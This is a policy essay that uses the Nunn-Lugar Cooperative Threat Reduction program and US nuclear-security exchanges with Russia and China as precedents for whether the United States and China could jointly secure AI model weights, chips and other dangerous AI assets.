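# Cooperative Threat Reduction as a precedent for securing dangerous AI assets among rival states

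## What the Nunn-Lugar program was and which AI assets it is compared with

The Nunn-Lugar program, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, is a United States effort, begun in 1991, to help former Soviet states guard, move and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is named after two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. Few governments have ever spent defence money on securing a recent enemy's arsenal, so the program is one source of evidence on whether rival states, above all the United States and China, could help each other protect dangerous artificial intelligence from theft.

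A coup by hardliners in Moscow failed in August 1991, and by the end of December the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Its long-range nuclear weapons were now in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, watchful police and soldiers who were paid regularly, but the money was running out. A guard who had gone months without wages might ignore a theft or sell what he was guarding.

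Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar legislation in November 1991, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. The law let the Defense Department use $400 million of its 1992 funds to help safely transport, store and dismantle nuclear, chemical and other weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. Another $300 million to $400 million a year followed through 1998.

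The Defense, Energy and State Departments came to share the work. The Defense and Energy Departments helped to eliminate missiles and other delivery systems and to secure stored warheads, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2014) describes. The Energy Department, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, also helped Russia improve security and record-keeping at sites that held nuclear material. The State Department paid for civilian research by former weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills abroad. Together the departments came to spend more than $1 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* traces how an emergency response to expected chaos became a broad effort to keep weapons from leaving the region. Most of the work inside Russia ended in the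 2010s, when Moscow no longer wanted it.

The United States offered the recipient states assistance, funding and joint protection. Assistance meant fences, detectors, locks, and training in how to use them. Funding meant money for work that the recipient could not or would not pay for. Joint protection meant people from both states working at the same site. A donor can supply any one of these without the others. For example, it can train guards at a seminar abroad without visiting the site they guard, or pay a local contractor and send only an auditor.

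### What there is to steal

Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Producing it takes large plants and years of work, so a thief who steals it skips the hardest step in building a bomb. Guards and alarms keep people away from it, and material accounting is meant to detect thefts they miss. Accounting involves measuring and recording the stock so that a loss appears as a difference between the records and the inventory. If a plant's records list 500 kilograms of plutonium and a careful measurement finds 492, either the measurement is wrong or 8 kilograms are missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate, treats roughly that amount as enough for one bomb.

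The AI assets worth stealing are more varied. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises the US Congress on China that the country may want model weights, the algorithms or tacit knowledge that go into training, or chips. Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. A company may spend months and a great deal of money on training, but the result is a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by working together and that nobody can fully write down. Chips are part of compute, the field's term for the specialised chips and data centers that companies use to train and run their models.

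Compute is the AI asset most like fissile material. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium because few companies can make them, they are physical objects with a location, and the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation above 95 per cent between compute and performance on standard tests. A government can count chips, track shipments and ask who holds them.

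The comparison with nuclear materials has limits. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, point out that chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up. They add that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Material accounting would also be less useful for weights, though this inference goes beyond what they write. An inventory can show that plutonium is missing, but a thief can copy a file of weights and leave the original in place. Even a perfect inventory of a company's files would therefore not show whether a copy exists elsewhere, and recovering one copy would not prove that it was the only one.

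Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to download. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) gives as examples DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5, which are Chinese, and gpt-oss and Gemma 4. Fences and audits can't secure a file that is already on the internet, so any analogue of Nunn-Lugar could cover only the weights that companies keep private. That excludes a good part of China's strong models from the comparison.

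These assets are a concern because of hazardous capabilities, the things a model can do that would help someone cause large-scale harm. Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on breaking into computer systems that a society depends on and engineering a pathogen. The threat to computer systems is no longer hypothetical. Lohn's April 2026 testimony mentions XBow, an AI company that ranked above every human on a leaderboard for finding software flaws in 2025, and Mythos, an Anthropic model that was not open to outsiders at the time. Lohn says that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, "they have to steal it." Lohn adds that such companies hold backlogs of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities, which are also worth stealing.

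### Paying, sharing and guarding together

People who call for rivals to "cooperate on AI security" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others at all.

The most demanding claim is that one rival should pay to secure the other's AI assets, the feature that made Nunn-Lugar distinctive. This makes sense only if the recipient lacks the money or skill to do it alone and will let the donor see where the money goes. It also assumes that the donor is better off when the recipient's assets are hard to reach, which some strategists would dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects the other to spy on its project and sabotage it. On that logic, American money spent on hardening a Chinese data center could weaken the threat that deters such a bid. They also want model weights kept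 away from terrorists, so they would presumably welcome some kinds of protection and fear others. The nuclear comparison cannot settle whether security measures can keep out a criminal gang while leaving a rival's intelligence service a way in.

A second, more limited claim is that rivals should share security methods, which does not require them to pay for each other's guards or open their facilities. The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from being armed without an authorised code. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, cites the American offer to share these locks as a reason to consider passing accident-prevention techniques to rivals. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same history but is more cautious. For example, a test of whether a model can help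 with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to be better at them. RAND therefore considers it safer to stick to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a modest exchange of technical best practices over anything resembling an arms control deal.

These proposals are mostly about safety (how an AI system behaves) and much less about security (who can get access to it), whereas Nunn-Lugar's work on nuclear material was about security. Sharing a method for making a model refuse dangerous requests carries different risks from sharing a method for stopping an employee from stealing the model's weights, so the case for sharing the first does not automatically extend to the second.

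The remaining claim is that rivals should protect or check some assets jointly. Joint protection is meant to keep third parties out, while checking is meant to establish whether the host is keeping a promise. Published AI proposals mostly involve checking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training, measured by the number of calculations involved. Because members would not take each other's word for it, they would track AI chips and verify what the chips were doing. Like some Nunn-Lugar work, this would be done jointly at rival sites, but its purpose would be to stop the host from training AI beyond the cap.

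### The comparison in print

Scholars have studied nuclear history for lessons about AI for about a decade, and Hatz's review of 43 such works is the best guide to their findings. Some works look at the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Others adapt deterrence theory. Many consider an international agency modelled on the IAEA, usually with doubts, and more recent work looks at how national regulators oversee reactors. Scholars generally make the comparison because both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do enormous damage. They also share much the same reservations: AI is software, it changes fast, private companies lead it, outsiders can hardly see what a developer is doing, and no event like Hiroshima has produced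 agreement about the danger.

Most of this literature is about rules, threats and inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), with its IAEA inspections, and the ban on chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for binding AI governance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett, Gerovitch and colleagues, 2024) includes among its case studies the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow cut their long-range nuclear forces and inspected each other. In AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner observe that the superpowers signed arms control agreements while competing hard in weapons and nuclear power. Nunn-Lugar was instead a form of aid, in which one side paid to strengthen the other's defences, whereas in an arms control treaty each side restrains itself and checks the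 other.

A smaller body of work comes closer to the program. Hatz singles out a 2024 article by Jeffrey Ding, "Keep your enemies safer", on when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding's explanation is based on the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. The more complex the technology, the more closely they have to work together to transfer it, and the more each risks revealing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) urges a role for the American national laboratories, including Sandia, in setting up talks with China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) collects reasons why rivals work together on strategic technologies. Its examples include the Open Skies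 Treaty on surveillance flights and the International Space Station.

The nearest thing to an explicit appeal to this history is a China Daily column, *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025). Castro argues for joint research, incident reporting and adversarial testing of AI models. The column's precedent is the lab-to-lab work of American and Soviet scientists on nuclear material security and reactor safety "during the Cold War". But the American program with Russia on material security began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and when Russia badly needed help, so it is weak evidence about what two confident rivals would do.

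As of December 2026, there seems to be no detailed published proposal for a Nunn-Lugar program for AI, with a budget, a list of sites and a right to audit, for American help to Chinese AI developers or the reverse. Hatz's review does not mention Nunn-Lugar. Anyone making the comparison has to build it from the program's records and from similar cases, and the result deserves less confidence than an argument that specialists have already examined closely.

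Hatz defends nuclear analogies in general against the complaint that the nuclear and AI fields are too different. Even without a close match, an analogy can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail, or make an ambitious idea respectable enough to discuss. That seems right, but it offers limited support for an aid program. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly from one field to the other requires close similarity, and paying for a rival's security would be such a transfer. Beijing could also easily read an offer to secure its laboratories as an attempt to lock in American dominance, which is why Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, according to Hatz's summary of Boudreaux and colleagues.

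The strength of the comparison depends first on whether the two states fear the same thieves. Some evidence suggests they do. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese members of a dialogue that has run since 2019, on whether their governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by groups outside any state's control. Third-party theft, meaning theft from one rival by anyone but the other, would contribute to that misuse. In Lohn's testimony, however, the thief is China itself. American officials thinking about AI weights today have to worry about theft by the proposed partner, whereas in the 1990s they worried mainly about who else might get Russian plutonium.

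Ownership is another difficulty. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that governments build and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies drive AI development and much of what they make is easy to replicate. The political setting has also changed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that nuclear-armed states are focusing on deterrence instead of cooperation. The report still finds more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than in most other areas, partly because worry about AI has already led to some modest steps.

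The table sets out the likenesses that the comparison assumes and the four differences most likely to break it.

| | Former Soviet Union in the 1990s | United States and China today |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumed likenesses** | | |
| Fear of third-party theft | Terrorists or another state might buy or steal fissile material | Criminals or terrorists might obtain weights with hazardous capabilities |
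| A scarce physical input | Uranium and plutonium need large plants | Advanced chips come from a few manufacturers |
| Experts with common ground | Weapons scientists on both sides knew the same physics | AI researchers on both sides work on similar systems |
| **Suspected differences** | | |
| Copying | Theft leaves a measurable gap | Theft can leave the original in place |
| Private ownership | Governments held the weapons and most of the material | Companies hold most of the weights and chips |
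| No collapsing state | Recipients lacked money and had lost much of their system of control | Both governments function and can pay for security |
| Dependence on goodwill | Access lasted while Moscow wanted the help | Access would have to begin amid open rivalry |

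## What the program's records show about how the aid worked and why it ended

A Nunn-Lugar project had to pass several stages before anyone installed security equipment. Someone had to discover a danger, and the recipient government had to agree to let Americans deal with it. The two governments then settled who would bear the legal risk, hired a contractor and agreed on access to the site. After installation, someone had to pay to maintain the equipment. Project Sapphire, the removal of about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994, is among the best-documented cases. Unusually, the Americans flew the material out instead of securing it on site.

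### Project Sapphire

The uranium lay in a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. It was left over from a secret Soviet submarine project for which Ulba had made fuel. The plant's director told the head of Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency about it in autumn 1992, according to *With Courage and Persistence*, the Pentagon's official history of the program (Harahan, 2014). Kazakhstan was preparing to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and open its plants to international inspectors, so it would have to guard the uranium to the inspectors' standards or get rid of it. Guarding it that well was hardly realistic because the plant had not paid its workers for months.

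Kazakhstan consented informally. Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022) describes how the director, Vitalii Mette, met Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy, in the office of a hunting equipment company in September 1993. In December, Mette sent Weber a note giving the amount of uranium and its enrichment. Officials in Washington asked for more information, then did not pursue the matter for a month. "We could not get anyone interested," a diplomat recalls in ADST's oral history *Operation Sapphire* (2020). The effort resumed after President Nursultan Nazarbayev, visiting Washington in February 1994, agreed to let an American expert see the uranium.

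The expert found that the uranium was about 90 per cent enriched, making it weapons-grade. Weber, who went along, reported a metal fence, primitive padlocks, no proper alarms, and packing crates marked for shipment to Iran. A Pentagon-led team first considered improving security at Ulba, a more typical Nunn-Lugar project. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), the team rejected this because the work would be expensive, Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep, and Washington could never be sure the uranium was safe.

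Russia also had to go along with the plan, because it might have claimed the uranium and because the planes needed to cross its airspace. An official at its atomic energy ministry asked for a share of the proceeds, so the Americans took the matter to more senior officials. Vice President Al Gore sent the Russian prime minister a letter worded to avoid asking for permission, and Nazarbayev telephoned President Boris Yeltsin, who promised not to interfere.

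Gore and Nazarbayev had already put the legal cover in place in December 1993, when they signed an umbrella agreement, the general contract for all Nunn-Lugar work in Kazakhstan. It and its implementing agreements exempted the United States from customs duties and local taxes and protected American officials and contractors from lawsuits. The drafters had missiles and bombers in mind and did not mention uranium shipments, but Harahan notes that the agreement was broad enough to fund one. The United States offered $16,000 a kilogram for the uranium, or roughly $10 million. Kazakhstan eventually received between $15 million and $20 million in cash and goods, including medical equipment, patrol vehicles and 102 computers.

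President Clinton signed the order on 7 October 1994, and three C-5 cargo planes left over the next two days. Of the 31 people on the team, 25 were technicians from Martin Marietta Energy Systems, an Energy Department contractor. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report* records that the team worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November. They moved about 2,200 kilograms of material, only part of it uranium, from 1,032 old containers into 448 shipping containers. After several days of bad weather and mechanical trouble, the planes took off on 20 and 21 November. Trucks carried the uranium on to Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

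The figure of 600 kilograms is rounded. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while the after-action report gives roughly 600 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The two figures can't both be exact, because 581 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment would contain only about 523 kilograms of uranium-235. Either reported amount would have been enough for some 20 bombs.

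Kassenova attributes the success above all to trust between the two governments. The National Interest's *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire*, an account by participants, also credits favorable circumstances and new methods. The circumstances seem more important than the trust, since Kazakhstan did not want the uranium, Russia did not claim it, and the United States had somewhere to put it. Relations at the plant were sometimes strained. One Ulba employee repeatedly gave the Americans false information and led two of them into a building where beryllium and uranium were burning. Because the Kazakh government wanted the job done, the team could largely keep that employee away from its work.

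Shipping the 600 kilograms of uranium out of Kazakhstan also meant that neither government had to maintain security for it there. The Americans left Ulba some equipment for guarding and recording its remaining material.

### Guarding material inside Russia

In 2001 the US Energy Department counted 603 metric tons of uranium and plutonium in Russia that thieves could easily carry off and use in a weapon, about a thousand times the amount that had been flown to Tennessee. There was too much to fly out, so American specialists had to protect most of it in Russian buildings.

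*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the work in detail and draws on visits to nine of the sites. American national laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian sites. Specialists from both countries assessed how a thief might get in, then made quick improvements, such as bricking up windows, strengthening doors and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material. Motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised accounts came later. At Mayak, a major plutonium producer, the specialists laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Each container had a bar code and a seal that showed tampering.

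The Energy Department designed most of these systems to stop a single employee or a small group of criminals. It gave lower priority to defending against terrorists with explosives, because it wanted to protect as much material as possible with a limited budget. American standards for similar sites were stricter.

Access was the main obstacle. The Americans wanted to enter buildings to confirm what was in them, design suitable protection, check the installation and see that staff used the equipment for its intended purpose. Russia's atomic energy ministry cited state secrets and kept them out of 104 of the 252 buildings that needed protection. Russia denied access to 93 of 127 buildings in its weapons complex, 11 of 89 at civilian sites, and none of the 36 that held naval fuel. The navy was also secretive, so secrecy alone does not explain the difference.

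The program got poor results where the Americans lacked access. At Sarov, Russia's main weapons design laboratory, they handed over equipment for Russian staff to install in closed buildings, and reviewers still judged the risk of theft high. At Elektrostal, a fuel factory, the ministry let the Americans protect only low-enriched uranium, which would be of little use for making a bomb.

In January 2000 the Energy Department offered a compromise for sites that would not admit a full team. A site could supply photographs and videotapes from before and after the work, admit a single inspector, or have its director certify the result in writing. The department would pay only after receiving the agreed evidence. This may be the most useful idea in the program's records for rivals who want to help each other without revealing secrets, but by February 2001 the department was still testing it at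 two weapons laboratories and had reached no agreement. GAO reported in 2003 that lack of access was still slowing the work. In 2007, according to GAO, the joint plan with Russia still left out two sites with vast amounts of material.

The security systems proved harder to maintain than the Energy Department had planned for. The auditors saw a gate that staff left open during the day because the combination locks were inconvenient. At another site, guards did nothing when the visitors set off the metal detectors. Officials at six of the nine sites said they would have trouble running the systems without American help. In 1995 the department had expected to finish installation by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001 it expected the whole program to cost about $2.2 billion and last until 2020, with about a third of the money for supporting and operating the systems after installation.

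### What the totals count

The program published its results mostly as counts of weapons destroyed and buildings protected. The weapons figures below come from Nunn and Lugar's foreword to Harahan's history, the nuclear material figures from the 2001 audit, and the spending total from GAO testimony in 2003.

| Total | Date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads deactivated | 2014 | Whether the owner dismantled them or put them in storage |
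| More than 2,500 nuclear-capable missiles destroyed, with 1,187 launchers, 155 bombers and 33 submarines | 2014 | How many would have gone anyway under arms control treaties |
| 192 of 603 metric tons of weapons-usable material in Russia under full or partial upgrades (32 per cent) | February 2001 | Whether staff use and maintain the equipment |
| 86 of those 192 tons under completed systems (14 per cent of the 603) | February 2001 | Whether the systems would stop a violent attack |
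| $6.4 billion for Defense, Energy and State Department programs in the former Soviet Union | First decade, to 2003 | How much risk the money removed |

All of these measure work done, and some measure it generously. By early 2001 the Energy Department had completed systems in 81 of the 252 buildings, almost a third, but those buildings held only 14 per cent of the material. A year earlier, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* had found that most of the 113 buildings then fitted with systems, in Russia and its neighbours, contained small amounts of material. The department later counted a building as "secured" after limited upgrades, even if it planned more work there.

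Nobody could count the thefts the program prevented, because that would require estimating how many would have happened without it, and nobody even knew how many had happened. The US intelligence community's *Annual Report to Congress* expressed concern about how much material thieves or insiders could have diverted over ten years. Soviet records were too poor to show how much was missing. In 2001 only a fifth of Russian sites with weapons-usable material were reporting to the new national inventory, so a loss elsewhere might never have shown up. A year with no known thefts could mean that the locks had worked or that no one had tried to steal anything. Nunn and Lugar themselves write that it is impossible to determine what tragedies their program averted. The program's totals also don't account for the possibility that American money freed Russian money for weapons.

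There is better evidence for the smaller claim that the new security systems reduced the risk of theft. Energy Department reviewers examined projects at 30 Russian sites and judged that the systems had done so at 22 of them. The reviewers relied mostly on documents and interviews, and their department was paying for the systems, but GAO's site visits broadly supported their findings. Alarms, strong doors and sealed containers make theft harder, though nobody can say how many thefts they prevented.

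### Paying the people who knew how

Physical security could not stop weapons scientists from sharing what they knew. After a trip to the region in November 1992, Nunn warned that scientists who could build weapons of mass destruction were struggling to support their families. In a July 1994 cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), the American embassy in Moscow, worried about theft of material, reported that staff at the two main Russian weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay.

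The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a similar center later opened in Kyiv. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centers paid them directly for the work. After Project Sapphire, a center in Kazakhstan financed seven projects worth $7.8 million that employed people at the former Soviet nuclear test site.

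A grant gave scientists a reason to stay in their country and some contact with foreign colleagues. It did not remove their knowledge, and nothing stopped them from advising another government while they received it. The centers could count the scientists they paid but had no way to measure what they knew. The centers' success also depended on the scientists having very little chance of earning more elsewhere. A grant of the size that kept a Russian physicist in work in 1994 would be too small to influence an engineer at a leading AI company today.

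### How cooperation with Russia ended

The work survived considerable political strain for about twenty years. Russia Matters, a Harvard website on Russia policy, says it had consistent support through changes of president in both countries. In 2005 Vladimir Putin and George W. Bush set a deadline of the end of 2008 for the agreed security upgrades. But by 2010 GAO was questioning whether senior Russian officials were still committed.

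In October 2012 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Moscow would not renew its 1992 umbrella agreement on the same terms, which placed nearly all the liability for accidents on Russia. The ministry said that Russia was now spending much more of its own money on disarmament and needed a more modern legal basis. The agreement expired in June 2013. Work on nuclear security continued under a narrower arrangement, attached to a multilateral agreement on nuclear clean-up, that gave the Americans some legal protection, but the Defense Department's work on missiles and chemical weapons in Russia ended.

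The remaining work lasted another eighteen months. In December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's actions in Ukraine, Moscow ended nearly all joint work on nuclear security. The Energy Department had expected to help until 2018. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes what was left undone at the 25 sites still in the program. At one, several kilometers of new fencing, towers and sensors were only partly installed. At another, the United States had set aside $1 million to move the guards closer to the material and $300,000 to update the alarm station's software, but Russia pulled out before signing the contracts.

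Congress then barred most new Energy Department spending on nuclear security in Russia, beginning with the 2015 budget. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but from 2017 only to deal with an urgent nuclear threat and only if the secretaries of defense and state agreed. No secretary had done so by the time of the 2020 audit. People who had worked on the program told the auditors that any new cooperation would have to treat Russia as an equal and would probably consist of training and exchanges of information.

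Equal status would not have guaranteed that the program survived political hostility, judging by New START, which bound both countries to the same limits and still lapsed in February 2026. Perry World House blames the lapse mainly on the war in Ukraine and on American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough to deal with China's growing one as well as Russia's. The treaty's limits stopped applying when it lapsed, whereas most of the program's fences and concrete blocks were presumably still standing after the Americans left.

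### Conditions behind the cooperation

The records point to five conditions. The evidence comes from one program, and all five conditions held at once in the early 1990s, so nobody can say with confidence which were essential.

One of the conditions under which the aid worked was that Russia was short of money. Russian requests for help grew after the rouble collapsed in 1998, and Moscow rejected the old terms once its finances had recovered. This timing is consistent with need having driven Russia's cooperation, although relations with Washington were also getting worse by then. If the aid depended on Russia's poverty, the precedent is of little use for judging whether aid could work between the United States and China.

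Both sides also feared theft by someone else. Kazakhstan knew that foreign buyers were interested in its uranium. After the attacks of September 2001, Russian generals asked for help moving hundreds of warheads by rail to safer storage. But American specialists worried most about insiders, while Russian site managers preferred to spend on keeping outsiders out. Experts told GAO in 2020 that protection against insiders was probably still inadequate.

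State custody made consent simpler because a few officials could grant it, but they could also refuse. Nazarbayev could give away the uranium at Ulba without a shareholder vote because his government controlled it. In Russia, the same kind of authority allowed a ministry to shut 104 buildings.

The stock of nuclear material could be counted, at least in principle. Technicians could weigh uranium, seal it in a container and check the seal a year later. This gave the donor some evidence of what its money had bought, even where the country's own inventory records were poor. The science centers had no comparable way to account for scientists' knowledge.

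The last condition was political consent, which either government could withdraw at any time. Defenders of the program argue, with good reason, that its benefits outlast the goodwill. Destroyed missiles cannot be used again, and the uranium from Ulba became fuel for power plants. Security upgrades can last too. Between the assessments GAO reported in 2010 and those made mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings for Russian sites' ability to maintain their systems rose by about half, and the number of low ratings fell by about half. Russia has since improved some of its regulations, and experts think its sites have probably kept up their defences against outsiders.

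The reply is strongest for weapons and material that no longer exist. A security upgrade keeps working only if the host replaces parts, trains guards and tests the alarms. By 2014 some cameras and monitoring equipment from the early years were already obsolete, and experts disagreed about whether Russia was spending enough to make up for the lost American money. The remaining upgrades may well still work, but the United States can't tell, because few Americans have visited the sites since 2014 and Moscow refused to let GAO interview Russian officials for its 2020 audit. Security at an AI company would probably decay faster after a similar break, because attackers keep finding new flaws in software, which therefore needs regular updates that a one-ton concrete block doesn't.

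## Other cases of nuclear rivals sharing security technology

American dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1960s and with China help show which conditions behind the Russian program mattered, because neither state was collapsing when the question of help came up. The Soviet Union did not need American money, and the United States sent none to China's weapons laboratories. The United States could offer both countries knowledge about security, if it could do so without revealing weapons knowledge.

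### Simple locks and complex ones

In "Keep your enemies safer", the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares several such cases, drawing partly on interviews with people who took part. He asks why the United States shared security technology with rivals in some cases and withheld it in others.

Ding argues that sharing depends first on how complex the technology is. If a device is simple, the donor can explain the principle and let the recipient build its own version. If it is complex, the recipient's engineers also need tacit knowledge, which they gain through joint work that may expose weapon secrets. The experts therefore have to know each other well enough to judge what they can safely say, which takes years.

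Some permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, have been complex, but early versions were little more than combination locks. A switch kept the arming circuit open until someone entered the right code. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, remarked that a 12-year-old could grasp the mechanics within minutes once given the concept. American officials could therefore describe the lock to the Soviets without handing over a device or a drawing, and Soviet engineers could design one to suit their own warheads.

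Later locks were harder to bypass because engineers built them deep into the warhead. Some disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. Related sensors kept a warhead inert until they detected the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration. An engineer designing such a device has to know how the particular warhead arms itself and which wires an intruder might cut or connect. An American who helped fit one to a Chinese warhead would therefore learn about that warhead and reveal something about American ones. Vaguer advice would be safer to give, but it might leave out the details that make the lock hard to defeat.

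China asked for help with these locks at least twice. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, brought back a request from a 1982 visit to China's nuclear test site. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading is debatable, because the treaty's ban on helping others make nuclear weapons covers help to states that have none, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. According to Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, Chinese scientists asked about older generations of the lock in the early 1990s. Again they got no help. In Ding's account, the two sides' experts had too little shared experience for the Americans to know how to discuss current locks without revealing too much. Clyde Layne,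 a Sandia scientist, recalled that the Chinese had confused the lock with a different security technique.

Complexity does not easily explain the second refusal. The older locks were simple, and Washington could have described them at little risk, as it had to Moscow. Suspicion of Chinese espionage and the political risk of helping Beijing's military after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square seem likelier reasons. Complexity helps explain how much contact a transfer requires, but governments also refuse transfers that require hardly any. The refusals may also have achieved little, since by 1994 Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos suspected that Russia had helped China with the locks.

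### The exchange with China's weapons laboratories

Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first went to China in March 1994, expecting that its nuclear complex might be in the same kind of trouble as Russia's. He found lax or non-existent safety and security practices at a civilian institute in Beijing, but China did not have the political and financial turmoil that had left Russian guards unpaid. Hecker concluded that China's weakness came from years of isolation and a lack of expertise. China is therefore a closer precedent than Russia for a functioning state that might want security advice but doesn't need help paying its guards.

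In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts between the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and their Chinese counterparts. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Prindle, who managed the program at Sandia, warned in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) against confusing it with the American work in Russia. The exchange with China had a much smaller budget, both sides contributed, and no money went to China.

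The American government limited the first projects in advance to arms control and nonproliferation, and a committee of officials from six agencies, chaired by the State Department, reviewed the work. American organisers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, coached their own scientists on how to handle sensitive questions, and decided which parts of the laboratories visitors could enter. Hecker found the supervision stifling. Los Alamos had hoped to start with basic science, as it had in Russia, and move on to weapon safety once the scientists trusted each other. Under the official process, the laboratory lost touch with the weapons designers it had come to know. If Ding is right that sensitive transfers depend on familiarity, such precautions reduce the risk of a leak but also slow the growth of the relationships that more ambitious work would need.

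The exchange held five major workshops in its first two years. At one in Beijing in August 1997, American scientists explained how their laboratories help the government decide which nuclear technologies to bar from export. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang, in the southwest, to attend. Prindle reports that the American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work.

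The largest project was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory just outside Beijing. It was meant to show Chinese officials how separate security devices could work as one system around a vault-like room containing real nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and instruments for measuring it without damaging it. The Americans provided intrusion sensors, a computer display for entries and alarms, and accounting software. Prindle wrote shortly before the event that using such a system at a working nuclear site was still under discussion, and the exchange ended before that happened.

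China also turned down American proposals, including one in 1996 to jointly record the ground tremors from mining in both countries. Scientists who monitor the nuclear test ban need such records to tell a mine blast from a bomb. The weapons academy said the work was outside its scope. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, feared revealing how powerful those tests had been. The fear was reasonable. The mining data looked harmless, but experts could have used them to learn how the local rock carries tremors, and then made better estimates of the tests' size from recordings that other countries already held.

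### The Cox Report

In 1998 a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October it extended the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles, and some information on six other American warheads. The committee's report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and could use it in its next generation of missiles. It also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without proper controls.

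Livermore replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning. Hecker cites two more independent reviews, which carry more weight because Livermore was defending its own conduct. Stanford scholars found that "some important and relevant facts are wrong" and that the Cox report gave readers no way to judge how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of Central Intelligence, found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It advised the government to assess contacts between the laboratories separately and noted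 their possible value for safety and nonproliferation.

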